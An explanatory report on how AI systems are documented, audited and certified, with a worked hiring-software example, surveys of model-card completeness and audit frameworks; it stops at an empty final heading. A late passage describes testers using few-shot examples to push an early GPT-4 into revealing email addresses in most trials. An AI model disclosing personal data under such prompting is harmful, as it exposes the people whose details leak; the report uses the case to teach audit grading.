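# Documentation for auditing and certifying AI systems, and how its scope varies with risk

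## What does it mean to document an AI system so that others can check it?

Technical documentation is the file a developer keeps on an AI system's purpose, design, data, testing and risks, so that others, such as auditors, certifiers, regulators and customers, can judge the system against set requirements. Most of these people had no part in building the system and some never run it, so they depend heavily on what the developer wrote down. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), a US telecommunications agency's digest of public comments, lists what many commenters wanted on file: design choices, the controls around the model, the make-up of the training data, the data the system uses in operation, and test results for each version. Laws and standards increasingly require such a file, and some, including the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI), require a fuller one for systems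 that look more dangerous.

### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and publicly claims that it wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of qualified applicants. The record supporting this claim is the company's test report. In the test, recruiters picked out 1,000 applications from qualified people, and version 3.1 of the software rejected 42 of them, or 4.2%. A checker also needs a criterion, such as a buyer's rule that the software may reject at most 5% of the qualified applicants in the test. The checker compares the record with the criterion to reach a verdict, which in this case is that the software passes.

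A different criterion can reverse the verdict on the same record. Suppose the software may reject at most 5% of applicants in any age group, and the report shows that 200 of the applicants were over 50. If the software rejected 18 of those 200 (9%) and 24 of the other 800 (3%), it fails. If the company didn't record applicants' ages, a checker can't tell whether the software passes.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for this kind of work, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts, because they determine which information the auditor collects. For example, an auditor who had only the overall 5% rule would have had no reason to ask for ages.

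Conformity assessment is broader than certification and covers any demonstration, whether by testing, inspection or audit, that something fulfils specified requirements. The result can be negative. If it is positive, someone may issue a statement saying so, and a statement issued by an independent body is a certification. According to ISO/IEC, such a statement conveys assurance but is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

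Under the ISO/IEC definition, a certificate shows only that a system met the requirements somebody specified, within a stated scope. Writers on AI sometimes expect more. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) treats certification as the culmination of the audit process and as a seal showing that a system meets the highest standards of quality and safety. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the limits of a certificate with a coffee pot. A standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element cannot give confidence in the electrical safety of the pot. Similarly, a certificate for the hiring software under the overall 5% rule would not show how the software performs for people over 50.

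ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that version 3.1 of a hiring system rejected 42 of 1,000 applicants. A claim that it will do as well on next year's applicants for nursing jobs needs validation, and the evidence for that kind of claim is nearly always weaker.

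An AI system is auditable if someone independent could carry out an audit of it, which depends on both the system and the organisation around it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is making its workings understandable to people. Both help an auditor. But if the hiring company published all its source code and kept no record of which version screened which applicant, nobody could investigate a complaint from last spring. Another company might publish nothing but keep thorough records and open them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, which would make its system auditable but not transparent.

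Claims themselves can also be uncheckable. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, deal with agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as sending email, and call a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy it refers to, including the version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes them
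- the rule for deciding.

The claim "our agent is safe" is too vague to check. So is "a person approves every external email", the claim an imaginary firm makes in a worked example. The checkable version is that, during March, every message the agent sent to an outside address with a file attached complied with version 3 of a named policy, which required a signed-in person to approve that recipient and that attachment beforehand. This claim is much narrower, since it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a batch at once. Making a claim checkable usually seems to narrow it, so a reader of a certificate should expect the certified claim to be narrower than the advertised one.

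Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on such a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. One email shown to have gone out without approval contradicts the March claim, even if half the other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every relevant email and that each one complied. A settings file that shows an approval step switched on leaves the claim undecidable, because it records what the agent could do and contains no emails. An auditor who finds a claim undecidable is supposed to name the missing record, so that the developer knows what to keep next time.

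### Why AI needs more records than ordinary software

A reviewer can find and read the rule that a conventional program uses to reject an applicant, because somebody wrote it, but a machine learning system may have no such rule. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) traces the new risks of AI to this difference, since the system learns its behaviour from large volumes of data instead of having a programmer fix it in advance. The hiring software's code could be identical whether the company trained it on a bank's past hiring decisions or a hospital's, yet the two versions would reject different people. The documentation therefore has to cover the data as well as the code. Audit AI, a commenter quoted by NTIA, said it should include at least everything someone would need to retrain the model, including the training schedule and the random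 seed. Hardly anyone will retrain a model that costs millions to train, but the list gives a fair idea of how much besides code shapes the result.

Test results are also estimates. The 42 rejections came from one sample of 1,000 people, and a 95% confidence interval around 4.2% runs from about 3.1% to 5.6%, so the software's long-run error rate could be above the advertised 5% even though it passed the buyer's test. A larger sample would narrow that range, but the figure would still depend on whose applications were tested.

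CatchBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, shows how far that dependence can go. It scores methods for spotting AI agents whose settings give them more permissions than their task needs, using 1,187 test cases from six sources. One set of rules had an overall F1 score of 0.654 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms), but its scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A trivial method that flags every case scored 0.601 overall and slightly beat the rules on two sources. On another source, a method that looked only at the order of the entries scored a perfect 1.000, so high scores there reflect how the data was assembled. Reporting only the 0.654 would be accurate but nearly useless to an auditor, who also needs the results by source, the trivial baseline, and the exact versions of the test and the thing tested. Developers do not yet have settled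 practices for recording this information. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

After an AI system is released, its developer may adjust the model or the software around it, and users may start doing something new with it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. That only works if somebody logs the changes. *Statement 4* of the Australian Government's AI technical standard, which requires agencies to make their AI systems auditable from end to end, suggests logging each modification along with who made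 it, under what authority and why.

The file therefore has to grow for as long as the system runs, and somebody has to keep it afterwards. The NTIA agrees that developers should keep it for some years after they retire a system. Among those who sent the NTIA comments, the law firm DLA Piper proposed three years, and a group of music-industry bodies proposed at least seven.

### Who does the checking, and of what

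When a company tests the hiring software it sells, that is a first-party check. When an employer tests the software before buying it, that is a second-party check, because the employer has an interest as a user. A third-party check is made by a laboratory that neither supplies the software nor uses it. The category depends on who controls the work, so under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant whom the company hires to run its internal audit is still doing first-party work. Governments are harder to classify. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as second parties, while NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* puts government in a separate category.

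The resulting statements have different names, which companies do not always use correctly in their brochures. A first-party statement is called a declaration and a third-party statement a certification, but second-party statements have no special name. An accreditation is a statement by an authoritative body that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial.

Verma and colleagues describe internal audits as useful to developers, who can use them to improve a system while building it. Outsiders don't much trust these audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. External audits are more credible, but one done after release may find a fault that has already done damage.

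Checks also differ in whether they assess a product or an organisation. Product certification would concern version 3.1 of the hiring software and its error rates. Management-system certification concerns the company. Carnahan and Phelps describe it as an assessment of documented policies and procedures, followed by continuing audits of whether the organisation carries them out. A company could hold a genuine management certificate because it has a procedure for comparing error rates across age groups and follows it. It could still be selling software that rejects 9% of qualified applicants over 50, because the certificate would not cover the software's error rates.

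Conversely, product checks can miss risks that come from the company itself. Brundage and colleagues, writing about the most capable AI models, argue that risk also comes from computing hardware and from how a company governs itself, and that a model can cause harm even if it is never released. They want auditors of these companies to look at the whole organisation, since no test of a released product would detect lax security around an unreleased one. An audit that broad may be excessive for a small vendor with a single product, but evidence about the organisation still covers different questions from evidence about the product.

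### Different readers, different files

Developers usually write several documents about a system, and a fact in one may be missing from the others. The hiring company might publish the 4.2% figure on its website. Its customers need practical details, such as which kinds of job the test covered and when a person should review a rejection. The auditor needs the 1,000 applications, which contain personal data that the company should not publish.

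In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) have drafted templates for NIST, which hopes they will become a voluntary standard. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), the templates cover datasets and models. Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft leaves whole systems to future work, so a developer has no set place to describe, for example, the step at which a person approves an agent's action. For many products, that step matters at least as much as the model.

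Auditors would still need private documents even if the public ones improved. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that auditors see the non-public material and give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. A thin public document is therefore poor evidence about the developer's private records, which may be excellent or may not exist.

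### Matching the effort to the risk

All this takes a lot of work, and Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. Risk-proportionate documentation is the idea that the more harm a system could do, the more its developer must write down and the more thoroughly others should check it. Time and skilled checkers are scarce, and they do more good on a system that decides who gets a job than on one that sorts holiday photographs.

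The idea of matching checks to risk is much older than AI regulation. World Trade Organization rules, which Carnahan and Phelps quote, forbid a country to check imports more strictly than it needs to for adequate confidence that they meet its requirements, "taking account of the risks non-conformity would create". In the United States, children's products must go through independent third-party testing, while for many other goods a supplier's own declaration is enough. Carnahan and Phelps give the usual conditions for relying on a supplier's declaration: the consequences of a failure are low, penalties for selling faulty goods are adequate, or somebody can take the goods off the market. The last condition is a poor fit for the hiring software. Its maker can withdraw version 3.1 in an afternoon, but that doesn't help the people who have already lost a job because the software wrongly rejected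 them.

In a companion guide, *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain how an agency should decide how much checking to require. The agency looks for a "confidence point" by weighing the risk that a product fails its requirements against the cost of demonstrating that it meets them. Risk here means how severe the consequences of failure would be and how often they would probably occur. The confidence point guides how rigorous the checks are and how independent the checker must be. Carnahan and Phelps stress that it is an estimate and that no formula produces it. They also write that the need for independence rests on "perceived risk", and "perceived" is accurate because someone has to judge the risk before most of the evidence about it exists.

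For an established product, there is evidence on which to base that judgement. Carnahan and Phelps would have an agency ask, among other things, whether the industry has a documented history of meeting its requirements and whether there are science-based methods for testing them. Toasters have both. A new kind of AI system often has no such history, and the methods for testing it are still in dispute.

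Overestimating the software's risk wastes money, but a company that underestimates it may never collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake. The company can guess from the software's purpose how badly a wrong rejection hurts an applicant, but it learns how often this happens to people over 50 only by running the test and recording ages. If an early judgement puts the software in a low risk class, the company may have no duty to record ages, and then the file contains nothing to show that the judgement was wrong. Reclassifying the software later helps only partly, because some records are hard to reconstruct, such as where the training data came from or what the developers tried and abandoned.

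Lawmakers can reduce the problem by basing a system's risk class mainly on its purpose rather than its behaviour, since only the purpose is known at the start. Classifying the system still requires judgement, and the first description of its purpose usually comes from its developer.

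## What do the documents contain, and how complete are they in practice?

A developer's file on an AI system usually combines several kinds of document. Researchers designed the best-known formats in 2018 and 2019, before any general law on AI existed, mainly to help people decide whether to use someone else's data or model. Auditors now read the same documents, but every format leaves out something they need.

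### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

A datasheet records why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and processed, and who distributes and maintains it. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, and *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) calls it a de facto standard. A datasheet for the hiring software might show that the training data came from a bank's past hiring decisions and that few of the applicants were over 50. An auditor would then have good reason to test the software on older applicants, but the datasheet wouldn't show how the software treats them, because it doesn't include error rates for models trained on the data. It may not even list those models, since a dataset's owner can't foresee every later use. Lucaj and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who reuse the data add themselves to a list of known uses.

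A model card is a short report on what a trained model is for, how well it performs under different conditions and where it falls short. Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the format in 2019. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the card is a text file that people can read before downloading the model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists the card's usual sections as training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to start. The hiring software's 4.2% error rate would belong under evaluation.

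A model card doesn't cover the product built around the model. *TechOps* gives the example of a model that turns customers' photographs into silhouettes so that an online clothes shop can recommend sizes. Its documentation reports that the model works well regardless of gender and skin tone, with a small but statistically detectable difference in accuracy between body shapes. Even for the body shapes it handled worst, its average error was smaller than that of a trained person taking measurements. But the shop's software makes further calculations from the silhouettes, which can magnify small errors. An auditor with only the model card couldn't tell whether the shop recommends the wrong size to some customers more often than to others. Lucaj and colleagues therefore advise the shop to test the whole system as well.

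FactSheets describe a whole AI service. Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed them in 2019 and modelled them on the supplier's declaration of conformity. They cover what a model card covers, as well as safety, security and the origin of the service's components. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of six common formats in which FactSheets met more of the draft EU AI Act's documentation requirements than the others did. Researchers who later compared 36 formats still found a gap in how they documented the whole system and its context of use.

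An auditor can learn from a FactSheet what the supplier promises, but needs other records to check whether the supplier keeps those promises. A FactSheet also describes the service in general, so an auditor can't use it to work out what happened to a particular applicant.

### Logs and change records

To investigate a particular decision, an auditor needs an event log, which the system writes automatically while it runs. Programmers kept such logs long before machine learning became common. In hiring software, each entry could hold the date, the application's number, the software version, the result, and the name of any person who reviewed it. An auditor could then establish which version rejected an applicant and whether anyone reviewed the decision.

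A complete log can still describe a wrong answer. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) propose a specification for records of AI answers, and they stress that a valid signature proves only that nobody has changed the record since it was signed. They also require a record to state when a measurement is missing, and why, instead of showing a zero. The same rule would help an auditor of the hiring software, because a zero under "complaints from applicants over 50" could mean either that there were no complaints or that nobody kept track of them.

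Ozturk and Aydiner both belong to the organisation that builds the system they tested, so their successes deserve some caution, but two of their failures show what records should include. In 118 of 221 selected cases, their software cut out the text containing the answer before the model received it. A log that listed only the retrieved documents would not have shown this. In another experiment, they found that their scoring program had counted false matches, but they couldn't rescore the results because they no longer had the original outputs. An auditor of the hiring software should ask for the 1,000 individual results, because nobody can recheck the 4.2% figure without them.

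Change records show what a developer altered between versions. They matter because the version in use may not be the one that was tested. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that all 13 of the AI companies assessed publish a change log. Six of them, including Amazon and Meta, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for customers to be sure which version they are using. Even a careful change log doesn't show how a change affected the error rate, so someone has to run the test again to find out.

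### Templates written for legal use

None of these formats started from a legal list of contents like the one in Annex IV of the EU AI Act. Most items in that list are broad, and researchers have tried to turn them into forms that people can fill in.

AI Cards are an early attempt, which Golpayegani and colleagues published in 2024, before the final text of the Act appeared. The card is a visual summary with nine sections:

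- general information
- intended use
- key components
- data processing
- human involvement
- risk profile
- quality
- changes planned in advance
- regulations and certificates.

Intended use has five parts. For the hiring software, the domain would be employment, the purpose would be to shortlist applicants, and the AI capability would be scoring text. The deployer would be the employer, and the subject would be the applicant. Describing each part separately makes it harder for a developer to rely on a phrase such as "supports HR teams".

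Each card also has a machine-readable version, in which every risk, consequence and countermeasure is a separate entry linked to the others. A program can search this file for any risk of discrimination that has no countermeasure, for example, but it can't check whether a listed countermeasure works. The worked example is an imaginary tool that watches students during online exams, and its listed risks include false alarms about students who wear glasses.

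The evidence that AI Cards are useful is limited. Golpayegani and colleagues presented the cards to 23 master's students in law and data protection, some of whom already held senior jobs, and then surveyed them. The students gave the cards a usability score of 66.3 out of 100 and mostly thought they would help with checking compliance. But they were commenting on an example and had not tried to assess a real system. The card also leaves the details of data and models to linked documents such as datasheets and model cards, so any information missing from those documents is missing from the card too.

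*TechOps*, from August 2025, sets out extensive documentation in separate templates for data, models and applications, so that each team documents its own work and refers to the others' documents instead of copying them. The data template covers origin, cleaning, labelling, access and deletion, while the model template covers design, training, test results, bias and explainability. The application template describes the whole product, including its users, prohibited uses, legal risk class and arrangements for human oversight. It also includes monitoring logs, incident reports, retraining logs and audit trails, so the same file describes how the system should work and records what has happened. Lucaj and colleagues want every finished version of a document frozen, so that an auditor can see what it contained when an earlier result was produced.

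The templates were tested by filling them in for three real cases: a dataset of skin tones, the silhouette model, and a system that watches construction sites for workers without protective equipment. The dataset's documentation makes it easy to see that most people in the dataset have light skin, so later developers know to check how their systems perform for people with darker skin.

Lucaj and colleagues also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry, and revised the templates in response. Several worried that the templates would overwhelm anyone who worked on only one part of a system. Two developers didn't see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns. Another objected that developers can hardly predict how people will misuse a product. Some found *TechOps* easier to follow than datasheets, which they thought too abstract.

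Lucaj and colleagues say that the templates provide enough documentation to certify compliance with the Act, but no certifier tested this by trying to reach a verdict from a completed set. Their interviews suggest only that developers can understand the templates.

### How much of a model card do developers fill in?

Model cards are the easiest documents to count because Hugging Face hosts so many of them publicly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of the site, found that 67% of models had a card. Half of the 1.25 million cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

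The best-known count of which sections model cards contain is now out of date. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect the sections in each of the 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022, when fewer than half of the models there had a card.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 cards by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
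| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Popular models had better cards, but more than half of the top 100 still had no evaluation section. The sections that did exist could lack useful detail. In the top 100, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer protects the developer but gives an auditor little information about how the model fails. Model-building tools appear to have automatically inserted about 85% of the environmental sections in the full sample.

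Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) made a newer and larger count in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They examined the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads, a cutoff that excludes most abandoned experiments. For each model, a program read the public page and filled in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model and what its developer has documented about it. The program found a licence for 73% of the models, training or reference datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. It found energy use for 19 models.

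Some of their other figures are hard to believe. The program found no statement of intended use and no performance metric for any model. Yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study that included 100 Hugging Face cards, reports evaluation metrics in over 90% of them and out-of-scope uses in about 60%. The zeros therefore probably reflect limits in what the program can extract, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its logic may affect which fields appear. The program can also overstate completeness. It recorded a description for nearly every model, but only 211 of those descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

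The figure for limitations was 17% in both 2022 and 2026. The samples and methods differ too much to prove that nothing changed, but there is no sign of improvement.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined only the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75% had at least some safety-related content, but only 21% had a policy on acceptable use. The 75% figure is generous because it is based on keywords, so a passing warning can count. The paper found that many safety sections amount to a sentence saying that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone tested it or when it failed.

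Among these 500, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered. This doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues, who compared the most popular models with everything else on the site, but it suggests that once a model is widely used, further demand does little to improve its card. The developer's habits matter more. Meta and Google mention safety topics more often than Alibaba does for its Qwen models.

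### What the largest developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, covers both companies that share their models for download and companies that keep them private. Hugging Face has little information about the second group. For the index's third edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The edition covers flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

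The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average in 2024 was 58, but changes to the index may explain much of the fall. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several stricter. They also added four companies, three of which scored well below the average. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

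The averages by topic are more useful to an auditor than the totals. Companies earned 75% of the points for advice on reducing risks in customers' products and 69% for their acceptable use policies. They earned 32% for risks, 26% for computing power and 15% for the basic properties of their training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.

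These scores measure only whether companies publish information. A company gets the point for disclosing a figure, and the scorers had no access to the internal records that would show whether it is right.

### Are the missing fields the ones an audit needs?

The sections most often left blank are mostly ones an auditor needs. The clearest exception is environmental impact, which is nearly always blank but which an auditor of hiring software could do without. Limitations, test results and safety risks are the next most often blank, and an audit can hardly start without them.

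Filling in the evaluation section might not be enough either. Liang and colleagues observed that cards tend to give one figure for the whole test set, which can hide errors that affect a particular group. A card for the hiring software written this way would report 4.2% with no breakdown by age, so an auditor could not use it to apply the age-group rule.

Missing information about training data also makes the existing test results harder to trust. If some of the 1,000 test applications had been in the software's training data, its 4.2% would be weak evidence of how it performs on new applicants. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Open models don't necessarily disclose more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that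 the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Developers are better at documenting a model's training, architecture and licence. Programmers need roughly this information to run or adapt the model, so model cards still serve the readers researchers designed them for.

The pattern has two plausible explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that some sections are harder to write than others. A developer can copy training settings from a configuration file, but describing limitations takes judgement and often more testing. Hugging Face's user research, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write. Better templates and examples would make these sections easier to write.

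The other explanation is that companies benefit from disclosing less. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could expose a company to lawsuits from customers, and that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. A template won't remove these incentives. The large companies in the index have enough staff to write whatever documentation they want, so this explanation seems stronger for them. For a small team sharing a model on Hugging Face, the difficulty of writing documentation may be enough to explain the gaps.

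### Do developers hold more than they publish?

Developers can reply that an auditor also sees their private records, so these figures understate what is on file.

The best evidence that many companies could disclose more than they had comes from the index, because its team asked companies directly. In 2024, companies that prepared reports for the index published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025, after seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

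Some companies set up new internal processes for the index, so some of their answers may not have been on file before they were asked. The scorers also gave credit to companies that said they lacked certain information and named who had it. IBM and Writer, for example, reported that they don't get full usage details from the businesses that deploy their models.

The companies that cooperated may be the ones with the best records. The summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the project contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. One that declined said its team was too busy. A company with complete, well-organised records would presumably find such a request fairly easy, though it might refuse for other reasons.

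Much less evidence comes from inside companies, and it is not encouraging. Of the 15 people Lucaj and colleagues interviewed, 13 were unaware of what the AI Act requires developers to document, and the other two had legal backgrounds. The interviews also suggest that developers mainly record what their tools capture automatically. Some didn't know what to write about data processed by an outside supplier. Fifteen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but none of the larger studies examined private files. Erfan and colleagues, for instance, warn that their results may not apply to private repositories.

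An auditor of a large developer can therefore expect to obtain much more documentation than the developer has published. When a smaller company has published only a brief model card, there is little reason to assume that it keeps more detailed documentation internally.

A company that builds its product on somebody else's open model may have only the public model card to work from. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the provider of a high-risk system must also document components from other suppliers, including how the training data was labelled, which the supplier may not have disclosed. Chae and colleagues found that developers of open models often train them on the output of other models and rarely disclose this in any standard way, so later users can't tell where a model's safety behaviour came from. If the company downloaded its language model from Hugging Face, the card probably had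 no limitations section. The company's own file will then have the same gap, unless the company tests the model itself or persuades the developer to answer its questions.

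## How does an auditor get from the documents to a verdict, and what can the documents hide?

An auditor starts from a file that the developer wrote, so a verdict that only repeats the file's claims is worth little. The auditor has to decide which claims to check against other evidence, such as raw test results, the running system or the people who built it.

### The stages of an audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) gives an early and much-cited description of the process. Its framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. It is for a company's own auditors, who check a system before release against ethical principles the company has declared, but the same stages would work with a law or a buyer's rule as the criterion. Raji and colleagues apply the stages to two imaginary products: a photo booth that takes a picture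 when it detects a smile, and a tool that screens families for signs of child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which criteria apply. They barely examine the system itself at this stage. The product team provides its requirements document, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. For the hiring software, they would also record that the audit concerns version 3.1, which kinds of job it covers, and whether the 5% limit applies to all applicants together or to each age group.

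In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built which part and how the parts fit together. They read the development history, interview engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of the ways a system could fail and how bad each failure would be. For the photo booth, the list includes the risk that the camera might never photograph people with autism or people from cultures with other customs about smiling. A false alarm from the child abuse detection tool could break up a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death.

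During artifact collection, the auditors work from a checklist of everything the development process should have produced, including datasheets and model cards. They gather these documents and note what is missing. Raji and colleagues expect gaps, because teams may have scattered their records or never made any. An auditor with enough authority can order the team to write a missing document, or can write it for them. Neither is as good as a record made at the time, because a datasheet written a year late depends on people's memories, and auditors who wrote it themselves are partly checking their own work. The existing documents help the auditors decide what to test. In the photo booth's datasheet, about 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger, so the auditors would have reason to test older faces.

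In the testing stage, the auditors choose inputs likely to provoke the failures on their list, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the criteria, agree on repairs with the engineers and write the report. The company might release the photo booth after retraining it on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off by default, but cancel the child abuse screening tool.

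The framework doesn't specify how similar the error rates for different groups have to be, so for now each auditor has to choose a threshold. Raji and colleagues suggest that AI ethics could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering.

### Following a claim down to the data

Suppose an auditor has the 1,000 individual results and wants to check the hiring company's 4.2% figure. The auditor first counts the rejections, then picks some applications at random and checks that each is genuine and that a recruiter had judged the applicant qualified before the software ran. If the recruiters had wrongly labelled 20 of the 1,000 applications, a random sample of 100 would have about an 88% chance of containing at least one of them. Finally, the auditor runs version 3.1 on all 1,000 applications. If it doesn't reject the same 42, the report may describe another version or other settings.

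All these checks can succeed even if the figure is badly misleading. Suppose the company collected 1,030 applications and quietly dropped 30 that the software had rejected. The true rate would be 72 out of 1,030, or 7.0%, but the remaining records would all be genuine, and a rerun would again give 42 rejections. To discover the omission, the auditor would need something from outside the test report, such as gaps in the numbering, an older copy of the data, or a recruiter who remembers handing over more applications.

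Interviews are therefore part of the evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Raji and colleagues want interviewers to ask about whatever the measurements leave out, including the values behind them. For example, somebody decided whether rejecting a good applicant is worse than letting a bad one through, and the test report may not record that decision.

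Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose another use for interviews, which is to check whether staff understand what they have built. AI now writes most new code at the leading AI companies, so a company can approve work that nobody there could explain. Under their proposal, an independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible, who may not use AI during the interview. Each key aspect must be understood by at least one of them. If they fail, development of that piece stops until they fix the problem. The evidence is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues found that people working on leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew. This suggests that the problem is real, but not that interviews would fix it.

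### From a legal requirement to a check

An auditor can apply a numerical limit, such as 5%, directly, but most requirements in the EU AI Act are too general for that. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 11 groups and 48 narrower requirements. It matches these with 66 verification activities taken from standards, audit manuals and research. Both notified bodies and providers checking their own systems could use the list.

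Each activity is either a control or a test. To verify a control, the auditor looks at procedures, responsibilities and records. A test measures how the system behaves under stated conditions. Each activity also has one or more targets, namely the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product. Four of the activities might look like this for the hiring software:

| Requirement | Verification activity | Type | Evidence for the hiring software |
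|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Confirm that a person can take over at any time | Control | A recruiter can reverse any rejection |
| Auditability | Verify that someone keeps and reviews detailed, tamper-evident logs | Control | The log of rejections, and notes from its last review |
| Fairness in algorithms | Verify the use of fairness metrics across protected groups | Test | Wrong rejections by age group |
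| Accuracy and uncertainty | Review whether confidence scores match performance | Test | How often the software is right when it is 90% sure |

Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. An auditor could complete even some of the tests from the documents alone. One test is to establish whether anyone has deliberately caused faults to check the system's resilience, and a report of such a trial might satisfy an auditor who never ran the system. The activities also have no pass marks. An auditor can verify that the hiring company compares age groups, but Buscemi and colleagues don't specify whether 9% for one group and 3% for the rest is acceptable. They offer the list as a shared reference that others can extend, not as a complete procedure.

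Their worked example is a system at Scania, a Swedish vehicle maker, that watches for cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries describe finished work, such as a trial with simulated attacks. Others are instructions for later, such as providing a datasheet or making sure there is a fallback if the model fails. The example shows that the activities make sense for a real product, but it doesn't include a verdict on whether the product complies.

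### Grading what the tests find

After testing, the auditor has to turn measurements into a finding. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The example follows the grading method of Eticas, which sells AI audits. The risk was that the model would reveal email addresses in its input.

When testers asked the model for an address directly, it revealed one in 0% of trials. When they first showed it an example of a model giving an address away, it did so in 51% of trials, and with three examples, in 84%. On the Eticas scale from 0 to 5, these rates correspond to severities of 1, 4 and 5. The highest severity determines the grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest. A developer who ran only the first test could truthfully document a leakage rate of zero. Reporting only the average of the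 three rates, 45%, would also hide the main finding, that the model consistently withheld addresses only when testers showed it no examples.

Part of the grade is a judgement about harm. A disclosure rate of 60% is rated at the top severity, but 30% is enough when the model has memorised the personal data from its training, because the user then doesn't know the data is exposed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these thresholds a first attempt. Eticas publishes them for this example but keeps its other thresholds private, so in most cases a reader can't recalculate an Eticas grade.

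### A developer certifies its own system

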